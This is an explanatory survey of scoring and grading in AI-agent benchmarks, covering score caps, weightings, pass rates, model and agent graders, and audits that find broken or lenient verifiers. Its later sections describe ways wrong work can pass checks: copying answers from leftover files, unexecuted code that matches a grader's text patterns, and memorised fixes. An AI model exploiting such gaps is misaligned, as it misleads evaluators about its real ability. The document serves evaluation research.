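Some designers cap the score after a serious fault instead of setting it to zero. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, splits the requirements for each deliverable into clauses. A clause counts as 1 if the agent satisfies it fully and 0.5 if partly, and the verifier averages these values. If any critical clause is unsatisfied, the score for that deliverable cannot exceed 0.40.

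A cap preserves differences between poor deliverables but removes them between better ones. A deliverable that misses one critical clause and satisfies everything else gets the same 0.40 as one that misses that clause and half of the others. An agent could also average 0.40, which would look respectable in a table of mean scores, without producing a single deliverable that meets all its critical requirements.

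AgentPex, a tool for finding failures in agents' recorded actions, caps the total score according to the size of the fault. As *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes it, the total is the weighted average of all checks or the lowest score on any critical check, whichever is smaller. Suppose a run scores 1.0 on nine checks and 0.6 on a tenth, critical check, all weighted equally. The average is 0.96, but the total is 0.6. This works well when the checks produce graded scores, but if the critical check can only return 0 or 1, the rule is the same as a gate.

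A rubric can also restrict compensation within a small group of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes grouping criteria so that the group earns credit only if all of them hold. In a transcription, for example, each bar could earn credit only if both its pitches and its rhythm were correct. A good bar could then still make up for a bad one, but correct pitches could not make up for wrong rhythm within a bar.

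### How much the weights matter

Weights can reverse a ranking even when every measurement stays the same. Here are two invented toolpaths, both without collisions:

| | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2.0 mm | Score with weights 0.70 and 0.30 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Agent B | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.860 |

Agent A's part is accurate over more of its surface, but 15% of its points are off by more than 2 mm, while Agent B's part has no error that large. Lowering the weight on the 0.3 mm share from the benchmark's 0.70 to just below about 0.65 would put B ahead. Which part is better depends on its use. If B's errors are leftover metal, another pass of the cutter might fix them.

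In *MBABench-2.0*, finance experts set weights that vary much more widely. When all 129 criteria apply, the correct file extension counts for 0.08% of the total and the accuracy of the final calculation for 10.36%, about 130 times as much. A financial model with a wrong final result could still, in principle, score almost 90%. Giving a criterion a heavy weight makes it harder for good scores elsewhere to offset a failure, but only a gate or a cap rules this out.

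Evidence from real agents suggests that moderate changes in weights often don't change which agent ranks first. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports written by agents, recalculated scores from one set of verdicts using seven weighting schemes. Claude came first in six, and GLM came first in the seventh, which counted only the criteria labelled "consensus" and dropped those labelled "differentiating". The lower places were less stable. Among the schemes that included both kinds of criteria, the correlation with the main ranking ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders).

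In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the agents' ranking stayed the same under all four alternative weightings, and each agent's average moved by less than 1.5 points. But the comparison included only three agents, so the ranking had few ways to change.

### Mean score and full-pass rate

Benchmarks also need to summarise scores across many tasks. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 64.7 and fully passed 38.1% of the tasks. A full pass scores 100, so full passes account for 38.1 of the 64.7 points. The other 26.6 points come from the remaining 61.9% of tasks, so the agent averaged about 43 on those. On the middle tier, the same calculation gives an average of 17 for the tasks it did not fully pass.

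As in *Bank-World*, each failed gate counts as a zero in the mean, so these averages do not measure how much of the work was finished.

Agents can swap places between the two measures, as in this invented example with five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Agent D | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 86 | 20% |

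A client who can't check the work would prefer agent C if its failures are obvious, such as empty folders. A client with an expert available to correct drafts might find agent D more useful.

ALE-Claw and Codex swapped places in this way in the June results, but on the easiest tier ALE-Claw's mean was only 2.7 points higher. Codex's mean had a standard deviation of 2 points over repeated runs, so that lead could easily be chance.

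Snorkel AI's November leaderboard has a clearer case, with two models that both ran in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the 122 tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5%, a difference of one task, but their mean scores were 48.4 and 58.9. On the tasks they did not fully pass, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 26 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash about 42. GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed less of these tasks or failed more gates, and the published averages don't show which.

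The pass rate also depends on what counts as a pass. Under the strict rule of Agents' Last Exam, a toolpath with one of its 10,000 points off by 1 mm would score 0.99993 and miss a full pass, unless the script rounds the result. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, passes runs that score at least 85% if no component scores below 3. Removing this minimum would let only five more runs pass, because runs with such a weak component rarely reach 85%.

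Moving the passing cutoff between 75% and 90% barely changes EverydayBench's ranking. At 95%, only 7.38% of runs pass and the order becomes less stable. The rankings by pass rate and by mean score are similar, with a correlation of 0.90, but individual agents can rank very differently on the two. For example, Qwen Code with GPT-6 Sol is seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate.

Different scoring rules can also explain part of a disagreement between benchmarks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight submissions that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks for making programs faster. The official rankings disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Rescoring SWE-fficiency's outputs with a pass rate like GSO's reduced the number of disagreements to 6, but applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the available GSO outputs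 increased it to 11, so sharing a rule does not ensure agreement.

When work must pass every check on a long list, a single grading error can make sound work fail. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) rescored stored verdicts under different rules in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 benchmarks. They found that almost no work may succeed under an all-pass rule, even when many individual checks pass. One of those benchmarks, HarveyAI-Lab, has about 60 checks for each legal task and requires all of them to pass.

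Vidgen and colleagues use the strict rule for their leaderboard, but they note that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a longer rubric in which only criteria labelled "crux" or "critical" can block a pass. Small faults therefore affect its pass rate less, but an attempt can pass with a fault that the rubric classes as major.

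## Models and agents as graders

The score depends on the verdicts from individual checks, however they are combined. A script can measure a machined surface, but an automatic benchmark needs a model judge or an agent to assess a slide or a rendered scene. A model judge is a language or vision model that grades what it receives, while an agent opens the files and runs programs to reach a verdict.

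### Narrow questions about images

Sun and colleagues avoid model judges in Agents' Last Exam wherever a deterministic check exists. Anyone can rerun a script on the saved files, but a provider can change or withdraw a model, making earlier scores impossible to reproduce. Broad grading questions are a risk even if the model stays the same, because they don't specify a standard and the model may accept anything plausible.

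A minority of tasks still need a model to grade them, mainly those that produce video clips, game screenshots or rendered scenes. The model answers narrow yes/no questions, each tied to visible evidence, and code turns the answers into a score, as with the copied role-playing game.

Suppose an agent has to rebuild a kitchen in a 3D program from a photograph. A designer could ask these four questions about the rendered image:

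| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the window to the left of the sink? | Yes | Yes |
| Are there four chairs at the table? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the lamp above the table switched on? | Yes | No |
| Does any object float above the floor? | No | No |

Three answers match, so the code returns 0.75. The model never gives a score, so it cannot overlook the lamp just because the rest of the kitchen is attractive. The designer can also test each question on images with known answers, which is much harder to do with a mark out of ten. A question whose correct answer is "no" guards against a model that tends to answer "yes".

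This works well when one picture contains all the evidence. In a banking task, the evidence for a criterion may be in a formula on the third sheet of a workbook, and the grader has to find it first.

### Four designs

Four existing graders would check the criterion "The revenue on slide 4 equals the revenue in the financial model" in different ways, mainly because they give the grading model different material.

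In Dücker and colleagues' configuration, AutoRubric gives the grading model a log of the agent's messages, commands and their output. The model judges each criterion in a separate call and cannot open the agent's files. It can find the command that put a number on a slide. But if the agent wrote a revenue formula into a workbook and never calculated it, the log may not contain the result.

Archipelago, the grader that Vidgen and colleagues released with APEX-Agents, compares the files before and after the run. It extracts text from the changed documents and judges each criterion in a separate model call. The model would probably see both revenue figures. It would have more trouble with a criterion about formulas or the position of a chart, because much of that information is lost when a document is converted to plain text.

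Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself, but follows a planned sequence. It locates the files that seem relevant, reads them, retrieves parts of the log and gives a verdict. It was designed for code generation, and its 2025 test covered 55 tasks with 365 requirements. Code is quite different from financial workbooks and slides.

Gandalf places a grading agent in the same environment the original agent used. The grading agent has a terminal, a file editor and the environment's tools. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and what code to run. For the revenue criterion, it could read the slide, recalculate the workbook and compare the two numbers. If they differed, it could look for the reason before deciding.

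A grader with free access to the files could change the work it is grading. Gandalf therefore starts only after the run has ended, works on a temporary copy of the files and uses a separate user account. It also grades many criteria in one session, so it doesn't have to reopen the same workbook for each one.

### BankerVerifierBench

To compare these graders against a large set of human verdicts, Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench from 24 randomly chosen BankerToolBench tasks, with one deliverable per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced half of the deliverables and GLM-5 the other half. Two bankers separately judged the original files against the tasks' 2,464 criteria and agreed 92.1% of the time. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. In the final set, the deliverables meet 66.3% of the criteria.

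Some of the bankers' agreement would occur by chance. If each banker marked 66.3% of the criteria as met, at random, both would say "met" 0.663² = 44.0% of the time and both would say "unmet" 0.337² = 11.4% of the time. They would therefore agree on about 55.3% without reading anything. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.921 - 0.553}{1 - 0.553} \approx 0.82$$

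Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result matches the reported kappa of 0.82.

The agreement rate also gives a rough idea of how often a single banker is wrong. Each verdict has only two options, so when the bankers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria, so each banker differed from the final verdict on about 4% of them on average. The true figure is somewhat higher if the senior reviewer overturned verdicts on which both agreed.

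### Measuring how well a grader finds faults

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a grader that always answers "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for unmet criteria, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of the truly unmet criteria that the grader finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

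$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A grader that always says "met" finds nothing and scores zero. One that always says "unmet" finds every fault, so its recall is 1, but only 33.7% of its verdicts are correct. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.337 \times 1}{0.337 + 1} \approx 0.504$$

A grader with no skill can score an F1 of 0.5 on this dataset. In an average pass, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash found 716 of the 831 unmet criteria (a recall of 0.862) and wrongly rejected 111 met ones (a precision of 0.866), for an F1 of 0.864.

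### Accuracy and cost

Dücker and colleagues also tested the graders on an internal dataset called OpenClaw. It has 396 criteria across 24 personal-assistant tasks, in which agents send messages, book services and manage calendars. All the results below use Gemini 3 Flash as the grading model, and the costs are for one pass over all 24 tasks.

| Grader | Main evidence | Banking: errors | Banking: cost | OpenClaw: errors | OpenClaw: cost |
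|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's environment | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | Text from changed files | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | The action log | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files read in a planned sequence | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

On the banking tasks, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance, but Gandalf cost about a fifth as much. Generating the deliverables cost $14.36. Grading them cost less than that with Gandalf and more than three times that with each of the other graders.

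AutoRubric can be expensive because it resends the full log for every criterion. The researchers stopped testing it with GPT-5.4 because a single task cost $189. On OpenClaw, AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf, evidently because the logs there are much cheaper to process. Its F1 was also close to Gandalf's, at 0.934 against 0.955. A designer with similar tasks and a limited budget could reasonably choose AutoRubric.

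Archipelago did badly on OpenClaw for a different reason. It correctly rejected nearly all of the 236 unmet criteria but also rejected about half of the 160 that people had judged met. Sending a message or creating a calendar event changes the state of an application, and a grader that mostly reads changed documents may miss these changes. The errors fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

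A newer or more expensive grading model does not always help. GPT-5.4 raised Gandalf's F1 on the banking tasks to 0.892, but GPT-5.4-Mini reached 0.883 at less than a third of the cost. Archipelago's F1 fell to 0.765 with GPT-5.4. On average, it wrongly rejected 238 more criteria per pass than with Gemini 3 Flash and wrongly accepted only 27 fewer.

An important limitation is that Gandalf's makers, Dücker and colleagues at Handshake AI Research, ran the study themselves and chose both the rival graders and the settings. They released the banking data and code, so others can repeat that part, but OpenClaw remains internal. The study also used only one deliverable per task, produced by models well behind the best current ones. Stronger agents could make subtler mistakes that are harder to catch.

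### Visual style and links between files

Gandalf, the best grader in the study, erred on 4.8% of criteria about whether a stated value matches the request or the source data, but on 16.1% of criteria about fonts, colours and layout. The other graders' error rates on these formatting criteria ranged from 16.2% to 25.0%.

A grader can find a font's size in a file's settings, but it has to see the rendered page to notice that a title overlaps the subtitle below it. People may also disagree about layout more often than about a number, in which case no grader could match the final verdicts perfectly.

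The weak results on links between files are more surprising. These criteria require the grader to trace a value from one place to another, for example from a workbook to a slide. Gandalf can open both files but was wrong on 15.4% of these criteria, while AutoRubric, which had only the log, was wrong on 14.1%. The difference is small, but it suggests access to the files isn't the main obstacle. A grader also has to find the right pair of cells among many with similar labels, then work out whether one depends on the other.

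### Guidance, extra tools and batch size

Gandalf can receive written guidance on the conventions of a profession, such as when accountants show a number as negative. It can also call the environment's data tools, which in the banking tasks supply market data and company filings. Dücker and colleagues switched each of these on and off while keeping the rest of the system the same:

| Data tools | Guidance | F1 | Cost per pass |
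|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.877 | $25.11 |
| On | Off | 0.881 | $24.93 |
| Off | On | 0.873 | $22.17 |
| Off | Off | 0.877 | $24.81 |

None of the differences in F1 is statistically clear. The guidance did make the grader stricter, and it returned "unmet" 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real faults but also rejected more sound work, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in F1.

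The researchers suggest that the extra help was redundant because many criteria already state the expected value and the agent had often saved the relevant market data among its files. Guidance and tools could matter more for a rubric that doesn't state the conventions. The experiment doesn't test whether free access to the files is useful, since the grader had a terminal in all four conditions.

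The number of criteria per session had a larger effect on cost. With 64 criteria per session, Gandalf's F1 was 0.858 and a pass cost $9.87. With 16 per session, F1 rose to 0.880 and the cost rose to $25.72. Using four criteria per session nearly tripled the cost, to $71.85, without improving F1.

Dücker and colleagues also compared Gandalf with RewardKit, a similar grader developed separately. With the same models, the two had nearly equal F1 scores on the banking tasks, but RewardKit cost 24% to 44% less. This suggests that the general approach matters more than the details of Gandalf.

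### From wrong verdicts to wrong scores

An error rate of 9.2% per criterion sounds tolerable until a benchmark needs all the verdicts to be right. For a rubric of 100 criteria, if the errors were independent, the chance of no error would be

$$(1 - 0.092)^{100} \approx 0.00006$$

or about 6 in 100,000. The average rubric would contain about nine wrong verdicts.

The mean score can still be close to the correct one, because a wrongly accepted criterion offsets a wrongly rejected one. Suppose the 100 criteria have equal weights and each error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The net error in the score then has a standard deviation of √9.2, or about 3 points out of 100. Its average over many tasks would be close to zero.

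This cancellation happened in the banking study. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf made about 111 false rejections and 115 false acceptances per pass. If every criterion counted equally, Gandalf's grades would put the share of criteria the agents met at 66.4%, compared with the true share of 66.3%.

With GPT-6.1 Sol as the grading model, Gandalf's F1 was similar, at 0.849. But it made only about 22 false acceptances, compared with about 266 false rejections, so its grades would show the agents meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Changing the grading model would lower the average by ten points even if the work stayed the same. A benchmark that updates its model judge has to regrade the old deliverables, or its users may mistake a drop like this for a real decline.

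The direction of the errors matters even more when a deliverable must pass every criterion. If it meets them all, only false rejections can make it fail. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected 6.8% of the met criteria. At that rate, again assuming independent errors, a perfect deliverable would pass a 100-criterion rubric less than once in 1,000 attempts. With four criteria, about the average in APEX-Agents, it would pass 75% of the time. An all-or-nothing rule therefore requires a far more accurate grader for a long rubric than for a short one.

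In practice, a grader's errors are not independent. If the grader opens an old draft of a workbook instead of the final version, it may get every figure in that workbook wrong. If it misreads an accounting convention, it may repeat the mistake in each criterion that uses it. Grading many criteria in one session probably makes the errors more correlated, because a wrong conclusion stays in the model's context.

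When errors cluster, the grader marks more rubrics entirely correctly than the calculation suggests, but makes far more than nine errors on others. The score of a single deliverable can then be off by much more than 3 points, even if the average over a benchmark is accurate. Running the grader again helps only when the errors vary between runs, so it won't correct the score if the model consistently misapplies a criterion.

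### Making the grader prove its claims

A grader with access to all the evidence can still look in the wrong place or accept the agent's claims about its own work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that must support each verdict with separately checked evidence. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI models.

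In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. One criterion requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. Sauron reaches a verdict in several steps:

1. A small model groups the criteria that are likely to need the same evidence.
2. For each group, an investigating agent searches the final files and the action log, retrieving only short extracts. Here it finds a total of $1,147 in the report, while the log shows that the account data gave $1,832.48.
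3. The investigator states each finding as a claim, with the exact location of its source.
4. A separate component retrieves the source again and checks the claim. Code checks exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage checks claims that need interpretation.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, and Sauron accepts it only if the verified claims support it. In this case the criterion is unmet.

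If the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report but cites a source that does not exist, the system rejects the claim and the investigator has to look again. If the investigator runs out of budget before settling a criterion, the verdict is "unmet" with a note that evidence is missing. Each verdict comes with a list of the claims behind it, so a person can check a disputed verdict without repeating the whole search.

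Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 criteria. Two people judged every criterion, agreeing on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grading model:

| Grader | F1, all criteria | F1, criteria about the process | F1, criteria about the outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
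| Gandalf | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| AutoRubric | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |

Sauron also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other grading models. But as in the banking study, the makers of the winning system configured its rivals, and some of their choices differ from those of Dücker and colleagues. AutoRubric received only the agent's final reply here, whereas it read the whole log in the banking study. Its score of 0.65 therefore shows how little a grader can learn from a final reply, not how well a model can grade from a log.

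Gandalf did not receive the log either, although it had access to the log in the banking study. The missing log probably explains part of Gandalf's larger deficit on criteria about the process, such as whether the agent consulted an account before reporting a total. The cost comparison also depends on the setup. Sanayei and colleagues limited Gandalf to 16 criteria per session, so an average rubric of 26 criteria needed more than one session, and a single session might have been cheaper.

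Archipelago's result looks inconsistent with its failure on OpenClaw, since both datasets consist of personal-assistant tasks. The results may differ because the teams prepared the data differently. Sanayei and colleagues converted the environment's state before and after the run into files, so Archipelago could detect changes it might otherwise have missed.

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 65 criteria, or 2.5%. In 48 of these, it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, for example by failing the agent over one subordinate clause. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed. Clearer criteria would therefore probably remove more of the remaining errors than a more thorough search for evidence.

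### Planted faults

The researchers also tested whether the graders could detect planted faults. They made 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean version and one faulty version. To create the faulty version, they removed a command from the log, replaced a command's result with an error, or added a false claim to the agent's reply. Each grader judged one criterion per version.

Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf detected 52% with 43% false alarms, barely better than guessing, but it did not have the log, and many of these faults are visible only there. With the full log, Gandalf detected 74% with 7% false alarms, and AutoRubric detected 84% with 13% false alarms.

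Access to the log was not enough to solve the hardest cases. In one type of fault, the log shows a successful command to save something, but the final state does not contain the change. Even with the log, Gandalf and AutoRubric flagged the clean versions slightly more often than the faulty ones. Sauron correctly separated the faulty and clean versions in every pair because it compares the log with the final state. But the test had only 49 such pairs, and the same team designed both the faults and the grader.

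Further tests on 860 criteria measured the effect of removing parts of Sauron. Removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the separate check of claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40%. That check is therefore expensive for the F1 it adds, although the improvement might be necessary for a benchmark with strict full-pass rules. Giving the model the entire log instead of short extracts raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost.

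### Reviewing the work before the agent finishes

A grader can also help while the agent can still correct its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of adding checks to an agent's run, using seven coding models. Some designs tell the agent to check its own work at the start, after each edit or when it tries to finish. In others, a separate model called a critic examines the work in the same environment and reports problems, and the agent revises the work.

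They measured the results with the existing tests for selected tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The critic had no part in the final score. Its review raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the design. Total cost rose by at most 25%, partly because the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, is inexpensive.

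The best form of self-checking rejected the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to continue. This raised scores by 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks, but designs of this kind cost at least about one and a half times as much as a normal run. An agent that overlooked a case while writing a program may well overlook it again while checking.

In one run, a separate critic found an error that the agent's own tests had missed. The agent had translated a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The critic tried a transaction that produced a negative number, and the Python program wrote a minus sign that the original would have left out, which broke the record's format. The agent reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the final tests.

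Results were similar on 18 visual and interactive tasks. In blind comparisons, human raters preferred artifacts made with review over those made without it by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The margin increased when the critic had to look at the rendered result.

Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree with Sanayei and colleagues about the value of the action log. Critics that read the log did better on Terminal-Bench but worse on the visual tasks, and their results on SWE-bench Verified were mixed. They also cost 29% to 43% more on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic only the task and the agent's changes by default.

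The two studies grade different things, which probably explains most of their disagreement about the log. Zhang and colleagues' critics look for defects in a program that they can run, and they can find many of these without the log. Sauron also has to judge whether the agent took certain steps, and its test without the log included planted faults that can be found only there. The log may not be worth including when a rubric covers only the finished files. But if a criterion requires the agent to consult a particular account first, the files may not show whether it did.

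## Wrong verdicts and gamed checks

A script can return a wrong score just as a model judge can, and sometimes the fault lies in the task itself. Suppose an agent has to work out a shop's revenue for March from a file of receipts. Its score can be wrong for four reasons:

| Cause | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection | The agent writes "12,400.00", but the verifier accepts only "12400" | Too low |
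| False acceptance | The agent forgets to subtract refunds, but the verifier only checks that the answer is a positive number | Too high |
| Broken task | The file of receipts stops at 20 March | Too low |
| Shortcut | The agent finds the answer in a leftover file and copies it | Too high |

A shortcut differs from an ordinary false acceptance because the deliverable may be correct. The copied revenue figure is right, but the run doesn't show that the agent can add up receipts. A stricter comparison would catch the missing refunds but still pass the copied figure.

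### Failure verdicts on computer-use benchmarks

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, investigated how often a recorded failure is really the agent's fault. They examined the full records, including screenshots, of 150 public runs that had scored zero on five benchmarks of web and desktop work. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 of these runs (10.7% of the 150), the agent had done what the task asked, but the verifier rejected it. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. Another five runs had too little evidence to decide.

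| Benchmark | Where the agent works | Failures examined | False rejections | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow, a business program | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | The open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

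The errors follow from how each benchmark works. WebArena often compares the agent's answer with stored text, and its verifier failed one agent that had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to live websites, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery.

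None of the 24 WorkArena failure verdicts in the sample was wrong, which may be because WorkArena checks specific fields in a database. But the sample is small. If 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

Deciding whether a verdict was wrong also took judgement. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The two human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Agreement between people and models was much lower, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32.

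Human agreement is modest, though it would probably be higher on an ordinary sample, since this one included every case on which the models disagreed. The measured error rate also depends a good deal on the judge. On the same 104 runs, Claude Sonnet found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups found 20.2% wrong. The published 95% interval for the overall result, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts only for sampling error from drawing 150 runs. The two models alone determined the final labels for the remaining 46 runs.

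The screenshots helped the models find false rejections. GPT-5.5 found 14 with them and eight without, and Claude Sonnet found ten with them and six without. Errors in a benchmark are therefore harder to find when only a text log is published.

Dong and colleagues sampled no runs that had passed, so their audit can't be used to estimate false acceptances. The passes could contain just as many wrong verdicts, so the 15.3% alone doesn't show that agents are better than their scores suggest.

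### Two audits of coding tasks

Unit tests can also give wrong verdicts. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in a real program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the request in 59.4% of the 138.

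In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific implementation details. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check functionality that the request leaves out. One request describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

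The audit covered tasks that a model kept failing, which are more likely than others to be flawed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up at least 16.4% of all 500, since the audit left out the other 362. The engineers also judged the tasks, not individual attempts, and an agent can still fail a flawed task because its code is wrong.

Some models passed flawed tasks anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request does not spell out. GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning includes the fact that a later version of the program introduced this parameter. The original fixes are public, so models can learn them in training. A test that rejects most correct solutions may then favour whichever model has memorised the published fix.

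OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). The audit did not examine the other 445 tasks as closely, so it may have missed some faults in them.

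Here "broken" includes tests that are too lenient. The engineers named tests that barely check the requested feature as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers were evidently more likely than the agents to notice that an incomplete fix could pass.

The best reported pass rate on these tasks was 80.3%. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. It could have passed them because of weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated names, or memory of the original fixes, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

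### Unsound work that passes

Measuring false acceptances requires examining passes or submitting work with known faults. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, used the second method on 82 public tasks of Agents' Last Exam that can run without a screen. An AI agent read the scoring code, about 43,000 lines, and reported 723 suspected defects. A second agent tried to refute each report, and 158 survived. The researchers then built submissions to expose 70 of these defects and ran them through the real verifiers.

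Of these 70 tests, 36 confirmed the defect, two refuted it and one failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the expert reference did not earn full marks in the researchers' setup. The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 describe a check that is too lenient and 29 describe one that is too strict. Most of the rest concern missing checks and crashes.

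The verifier for one data pipeline compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a pipeline that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a medical statistics task, the verifier searches the agent's program for five text patterns, but a single line of code that never runs can contain them all. This verifier passed a solution that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers. Another verifier makes the opposite error, giving zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

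These defects show what kinds of wrong work could pass, but not how often real agents submit it. An agent has little reason to assign every transaction to an unknown customer unless it knows how the verifier works. The 27 tasks are therefore a better measure of how exposed the benchmark is to shortcuts than of how wrong its June scores were.

The same researchers' results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 come closer to giving an error rate. They made 133 altered submissions for 33 tasks by cutting short the reference program or corrupting its output. The official tests accepted 44 of them. People examined these 44 and found that ten were faulty and 34 still met every requirement, for instance because the cut had removed only a printed message. If all 89 rejected submissions were also faulty, the tests accepted ten out of 99 faulty submissions, or about 10%. The same calculation for a set of scientific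 tasks gives five out of 105, or about 5%.

Mechanical damage is probably easier to detect than an agent's own mistakes. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier accepted or rejected the finished work of agents on retail tasks. It accepted 54 of the 137 runs with a wrong outcome (39%) and rejected 16 of the 92 runs with a correct outcome (17%). Model verifiers in *TeamBench* (2026) wrongly accepted an even higher share, 49.4% of the runs that the benchmark's own grader failed.

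People also pass unsound work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 AgentRewardBench runs that human annotators had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured by a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. This is one expert's opinion of a small sample, but it is a reason not to treat human labels as beyond doubt.

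The errors an audit finds depend partly on which cases it examines. OpenAI chose coding tasks that models failed or that looked suspicious, and found mostly strict tests and incomplete requests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues wrote faulty submissions and found mostly lenient checks. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its suite's verifiers, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. The suite's developers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Developers who investigate surprising failures but not surprising passes will tend to make their checks more lenient over time.

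### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

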